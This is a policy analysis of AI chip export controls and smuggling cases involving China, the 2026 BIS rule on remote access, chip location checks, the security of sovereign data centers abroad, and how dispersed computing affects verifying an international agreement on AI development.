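If every chip in the two largest known cases had gone to China, they would equal about 12 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's world total and Epoch AI's estimate of China's share imply for the country. Megaspeed had 136,000 chips and paid about $35,000 for each, including its other hardware. At that price, the $510 million in the indictment would buy about 15,000 chips and the full $2.5 billion about 71,000. The 12 percent figure uses the larger number and counts each chip as one H100, which understates the computing power of the newest ones. Nobody has shown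 that more than a fraction of these chips went to China.

The other cases are smaller or less clear. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists five U.S. federal prosecutions. Singapore has charged an executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips.

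Almost all of this trade seems to have gone through ordinary commercial companies. Megaspeed is a private cloud business, and the indictment describes OBON, despite its link to Thailand's national effort, as a company that bought servers and passed them on. Neither the charges nor Bloomberg's reporting shows servers leaving a government-sponsored data center. A government that has spent public money on scarce chips has good reason to keep them, while a reseller can make more money by selling them. The best-known cases of remote access, such as ByteDance's use of Oracle and Google, also involve commercial providers.

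The critics' claim that sovereign data centers are the main leak is therefore weak. Their stronger argument is that sovereign AI makes very large orders look normal in countries where BIS has few inspectors. Nvidia's own vetting did not make up for the lack of inspectors. Besides Siam AI's link to OBON, two official Nvidia partners based in Singapore have come under investigation for possible trade violations, and a third partner's parent company, in China, disclosed to Beijing that it had bought servers containing banned chips. According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's customer checks by October 2026.

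### A year of doubt, then a rule for renting

The Trump administration created part of the enforcement problem when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025. The Framework had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into its new worldwide requirement, at least for the most powerful chips. Abandoning it left exporters unsure whether they still needed a license to supply, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

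BIS took a year to clear this up. Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the finding would have little practical effect but said it added to the confusion.

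On May 31, 2026, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It confirmed that exporters still needed a license for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. "Bona fide" data-center operators could keep using the chips they had, but BIS did not define "bona fide." The guidance did not address renting chips.

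Renting became a priority in November. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access and stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

Reports about Huang's position conflict because it changed twice within a month. On November 18, Nvidia's new chair ruled out his return, but the board reinstated him five days later (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). He is again Nvidia's chief executive and president, and a board member. The board said that, based on input from senior US officials, it was confident his return posed no national security risk.

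The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or about 300 GB300s or fewer.

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, to train its V3 model in 2024. With 760 such chips, the same training would have taken about five months instead of two. A customer under the threshold could still train a useful model or serve many users, but it could not keep up with companies using 100,000 newer chips.

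BIS applies the threshold to each data center, or to a group of data centers that share work over a network, anywhere in the world, including American-owned sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if someone later transfers them or changes their use, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which could matter a good deal to ByteDance because TikTok depends on one.

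The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, though exporters must report the sales. An American cloud company that rents chips in Malaysia to ByteDance can still import them without a license, but the rental now brings the chips under the new control. A Malaysian company, or a national program that wants to own its machines, needs a license to import them. The rule therefore gives governments in these five countries a reason to let American companies run their "sovereign" computing, while G42 can import chips without a license.

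It will be hard to check who rents which chips. A customs officer can count servers, but only the data-center operator has good records of its customers, and an exporter is responsible only for what it knows. As in the Gulf, the penalty for existing operators depends on whether they want more American chips later.

### The shipment freeze

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro passed the message on to buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The report relied on three people familiar with the matter, who did not know whether the halt would continue after the compliance issues were sorted out. Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro had not commented when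 the story appeared.

If the report is right, one American company stopped new supplies to four countries within days, even though other companies build and sell the servers. The spread of computing to more countries has not weakened that kind of control, because every new Nvidia data center still depends on Nvidia. But the halt also affected lawful buyers, and it did nothing about chips already in the region.

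Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 also show that Nvidia can cut off a country more reliably than a single customer. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors and server makers, so it may not know who the final buyer is.

### What a location check can prove

Several members of Congress want chips to help report where they are. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther from the server than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

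If the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back. The chip is therefore within 300 kilometers, as long as nobody has copied the key. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, because ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip look distant.

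Such a check could have helped in the OBON case. Prosecutors say the defendants tried to deceive both Super Micro's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors about where the servers were, and a signed reply from each chip would have been harder to fake. It would have helped less with Megaspeed, because the check can't distinguish an unpowered chip in a warehouse from one kept offline in China, since neither replies. The check also can't identify the user, because a chip near Singapore replies just as quickly whether a Malaysian bank or ByteDance is renting it.

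Nvidia has objected to government requirements for built-in controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and "kill switches" would give hackers weaknesses to exploit and damage trust in American technology. This is a serious objection to a device that lets someone else shut a chip down, but it is weaker against a timing check, which only needs the chip to answer a message. Even so, any extra code can have flaws, and foreign buyers may suspect that it does more than advertised.

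In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can help show where chips are. It could help an honest operator reassure the US government, but a company planning to divert its chips would presumably not install it.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn of diversion. John Moolenaar backs the House version and has sought chip controls through the annual defense bill. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the export control law so that BIS could regulate chip rentals directly instead of through the sale of the chips.

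## Whether dispersed clusters can be secured and brought under an agreement

Even if a chip stays at its declared site and serves only approved customers, thieves could copy the models that run on it, the host government could seize it, or an enemy could bomb the building. And if governments ever try to limit AI development, every country with a large cluster will have to agree to the limits.

### What a host or an intruder could gain

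A frontier-scale cluster is a group of linked AI chips large enough to train or run the most capable models of its time. The easiest thing to steal from it is a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Whoever copies the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

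Keeping training in the United States doesn't remove this risk, because a company can't run a model in Abu Dhabi without putting a copy of the weights there. In a letter to the administration, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds asked for rules that would keep most of the computing for frontier training at home and impose strong security on data centers abroad.

A host government could also seize the machines. G42's first license covered chips equal to about 88,000 H100s, roughly 43 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. At the same efficiency, those chips could repeat that two-month training run in less than two days. But the government would lose its supply of newer chips, so seizure makes sense mainly for a state that expects to be cut off anyway. The host could interrupt service with less effort by cutting the power.

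Publicly known safeguards mostly govern who may enter the building. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes license conditions for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE that restrict access by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations. G42 has also built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers. Stargate UAE is harder to secure because G42, its landlord, will have physical access to machines that hold American companies' model weights.

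A War on the Rocks article proposes keeping the weights of frontier models in hardware enclaves, which shield data even from the machine's owner, and logging every access for American auditors. Contracts would automatically cut a site's computing quota if barred vendors or staff touched the system. Nvidia's chips already offer a form of enclave, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

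American sites may not be secure either, so foreign sites add to an existing risk. The research organization RAND grades AI developers' security on a five-level scale. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Keeping copies of a model's weights at more sites generally raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. If each site had a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year (an invented figure) and thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. But having more sites reduces the harm from interruptions, since a company with ten equal sites loses only a tenth of its capacity when one shuts down.

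### What the war with Iran showed

Before the war, CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* warned that Gulf data centers could become targets, as oil facilities had. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi processing plants disrupted nearly half the kingdom's oil production. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

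The warning proved correct within months. Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack by bombing Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The strikes suggest that a government at war with the United States will target American cloud facilities in the Gulf, but they are weaker evidence of how a large AI cluster would fare, since Stargate UAE was not yet running. Its first gigawatt will put about $30 billion of equipment within range of the same weapons, and an attacker could shut it down by hitting only its power supply.

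The UAE's plan to spread the later phases of its campus over several sites is sensible protection against missiles, but it creates more sites to inspect and guard against theft. The war showed that American companies could lose the use of Gulf chips when Washington needed them most, but it did not show that those chips are more likely to end up in China.

### Anthropic takes Gulf money but warns against Gulf data centers

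Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has tried to separate Gulf investment from Gulf computing. In April 2025 it supported the AI Diffusion Framework. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* called for a stronger rule and more enforcement funding for BIS, and warned that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the May deadline.

A few months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more in available capital, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier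 without it. The company had refused Saudi money the year before on national security grounds.

Amodei did not extend this compromise to hardware. Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic Saying It's Okay* reports that he called it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware. He considered selling services to the region a "pure positive as long as we don't build data centers there", provided the company enforced its usage policy.

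The distinction between shareholders and hosts makes sense for security, because a host has physical access to the machines while a shareholder has a claim on profits. But investment can also bring influence, because a company that expects to raise money again has a reason not to offend its investors.

Both countries have since invested in Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund first invested in September 2025 and joined two larger rounds in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported. It also backed the $65 billion round, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the same national security adviser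 who controls G42.

Anthropic's stated construction plans are elsewhere. Its *Policy* page lists a $50 billion investment in American computing and says the company is exploring data centers in other democratic countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Washington to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through smuggling or using them through foreign data centers, and to promote "trusted" American hardware and models abroad. The Trump administration counts the UAE among its trusted partners, but Amodei's 2025 objection would rule it out as a host.

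Anthropic also argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would improve the chances of productive safety talks with China. The argument may be right, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the controls it recommends, so Beijing has reason to doubt its motive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps, the last of which was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. It also called on Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips to China and to crack down on remote access. Beijing dismissed the plan, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for coordinating with China on safety without relaxing export controls.

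### Why more hosts could make an agreement harder

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations used to train a model and verify the cap by tracking chips. Such a cap fails if a country outside the agreement can train a model that exceeds it, so every state with a frontier-scale cluster has to take part. On this argument, the spread of clusters makes an agreement harder to reach, because each new host is one more government that must consent, admit inspectors and give up whatever it hoped to gain.

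Every host needs to take part, even countries with a small share of the world's computing power. A country with 5 percent of it, or about 850,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under four days. Belfield describes that level as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny in 2024. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes around 70 million H100-hours.

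Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that concentrating chips, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation in an agreement is crucial. They list tracking and centralizing existing chips among the tasks that need to start early, since an agreement would otherwise have to begin by finding the chips.

### How inspectors would check a large site

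At a full one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with about 320,000 GB300s, inspectors would first count the chips and compare the total with the operator's declaration. They would then install security cameras to check that no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately because it requires access but no new technology. Remote location checks could replace some visits, as long as nobody extracted the chips' secret keys.

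Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. To rule out a forbidden training run, the operator would keep a record of every chip's work and show that the hours left over were too few for one. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a run that broke it would take about 28 million GB300-hours. The site has about 230 million chip-hours in a month, so an operator that accounted for 90 percent of them would leave 23 million unexplained, too few for such a run. But the operator could spread the run over six months, and to rule that out it would have to account for about 98 percent of the chip-hours in that period.

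Inspectors must also check that the record is true, which they could do by rerunning parts of a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. Neither side would want to expose its code and data to the other, so the reruns would have to happen in a data center that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably recognize training from a chip's power use if a government was trying to fool them.

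A more promising check is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide the site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A link of one megabyte per second can carry about a million characters of English text each second, which is enough for answering users. Training across groups requires far more bandwidth because the groups must exchange updates to the whole model. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each full exchange is two terabytes and would take 23 days over that link. Compression could shorten this, but a large training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The same limit would protect the weights, since a thief would need more than 11 days to send a one-terabyte model out of the building.

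Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for them. The host country would then have to admit foreign inspectors, possibly Chinese ones, to a building that may also serve its armed forces. This is a substantial concession, and every additional host would have to make it.

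A gigawatt site is hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing is easier to detect than data or algorithms because large-scale development needs so much equipment. Sovereign projects are especially visible because governments like to announce them. One big campus would also be much easier for inspectors to watch than the same chips scattered among resellers.

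A government that signed an agreement and meant to cheat would avoid its best-known campus. Scher and Thiergart expect it to split the computing among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. That many chips would need about 16 megawatts at the power per chip planned for Humain's Saudi site, no more than many ordinary data centers use. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

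### Chips in exchange for inspections

The countries building sovereign data centers mostly import their chips, which gives exporters leverage. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. Exporters would start by registering every chip under a unique identity. They would later add records of each change of custody, random audits and security features on the chips.

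Belfield thinks AI chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

G42's concessions to keep its chip supply suggest that such pressure works. A government that lets its national champion discuss a sale to American companies would probably also accept inspectors.

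The United States, however, is moving in the opposite direction by waiving licenses for approved Emirati buyers. To enforce an agreement through chip supply, it would have to withdraw access that countries already have, which is politically harder than attaching conditions from the start.

Chips already delivered become less of an obstacle as long as the industry keeps growing. If the world's computing power continues to increase 3.3-fold a year, today's stock will make up only about 9 percent of the total in two years. A country cut off from new chips would soon fall behind, but it could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations on its old ones. A cutoff would therefore work better for keeping a country from the frontier than for enforcing a fixed limit on training.

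### Safeguards built into the chip

Another way to reassure other governments is to build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate security processor that would accompany each AI chip. It could save parts of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips it connects to. A tamper-resistant case would protect the processor and the chip. Hosts would have to admit fewer foreign inspectors, so they would have less reason to refuse an agreement.

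But they would have to trust the device, and many would suspect an American backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest an open international design, or two processors made by rival blocs, with the chip locking itself if their outputs differ. They think the idea would still be viable even if the second processor raised the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent. Nvidia's objection to "kill switches" applies more strongly here than to a location check, because some versions of the device could stop a chip from working.

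Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors could test a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had compromised *n* devices, the chance of the sample including at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 devices but only 1 percent for ten. Sampling could therefore expose preparations for a secret training run, which takes thousands of chips. It would be unlikely to expose preparations for stealing a model, because Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough for that.

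Governments would also have to register the millions of powerful chips that companies have already installed without the device. Those chips would still need human inspectors until newer ones outnumbered them.

### Two states or ten

If the United States and China held nearly all frontier computing, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposed agreement, the chance that both would accept would be 0.8², or 64 percent. If ten states held significant shares and each had the same independent chance of accepting, the chance that all ten would accept would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

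That calculation assumes that nobody can influence the other eight. If they depend on American chips and Washington makes the supply conditional, each might be 98 percent likely to follow once the United States and China have agreed.

| | Two states | Ten independent states | Ten states, eight dependent on American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each accepts | 80% | 80% | 80% for the US and China, 98% for the rest |
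| Chance that all accept | 64% | 11% | 54% |
| Countries to inspect | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The probabilities are made up, but the comparison shows how much depends on whether the additional hosts can make their own decisions. A common inspectorate would also matter, because if each state insisted on sending its own inspectors to all the others, two states would need one mutual arrangement and ten would need 45.

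Host countries could also negotiate as a group. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for spreading computing across a coalition of democracies, because none of them can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. If the members accepted common rules, an agreement would face fewer separate vetoes than there are members. But the European Union's complaints about the Diffusion Framework suggest that members would not simply accept rules written by the United States.

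China's consent may be the hardest to get in all three cases. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Selling fewer chips to Abu Dhabi would not get China to agree. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together hold most of the world's AI computing power, which puts the present distribution closer to the two-state case.

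As long as the other hosts depend on one supplier, that supplier can make refusing an agreement very damaging for them, if it is willing to. The case against dispersal is therefore weak where it assumes that each new host has an independent veto. Even so, every host must still take part, and inspectors must still visit each one.

If hosts can buy comparable chips elsewhere, they regain their veto and the whole argument stands. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it cannot yet supply clusters on this scale, and if China had joined the agreement, it would have its own reason to withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Dispersal would do the most damage if a major supplier remained outside the agreement and could sell to anyone who refused inspections.
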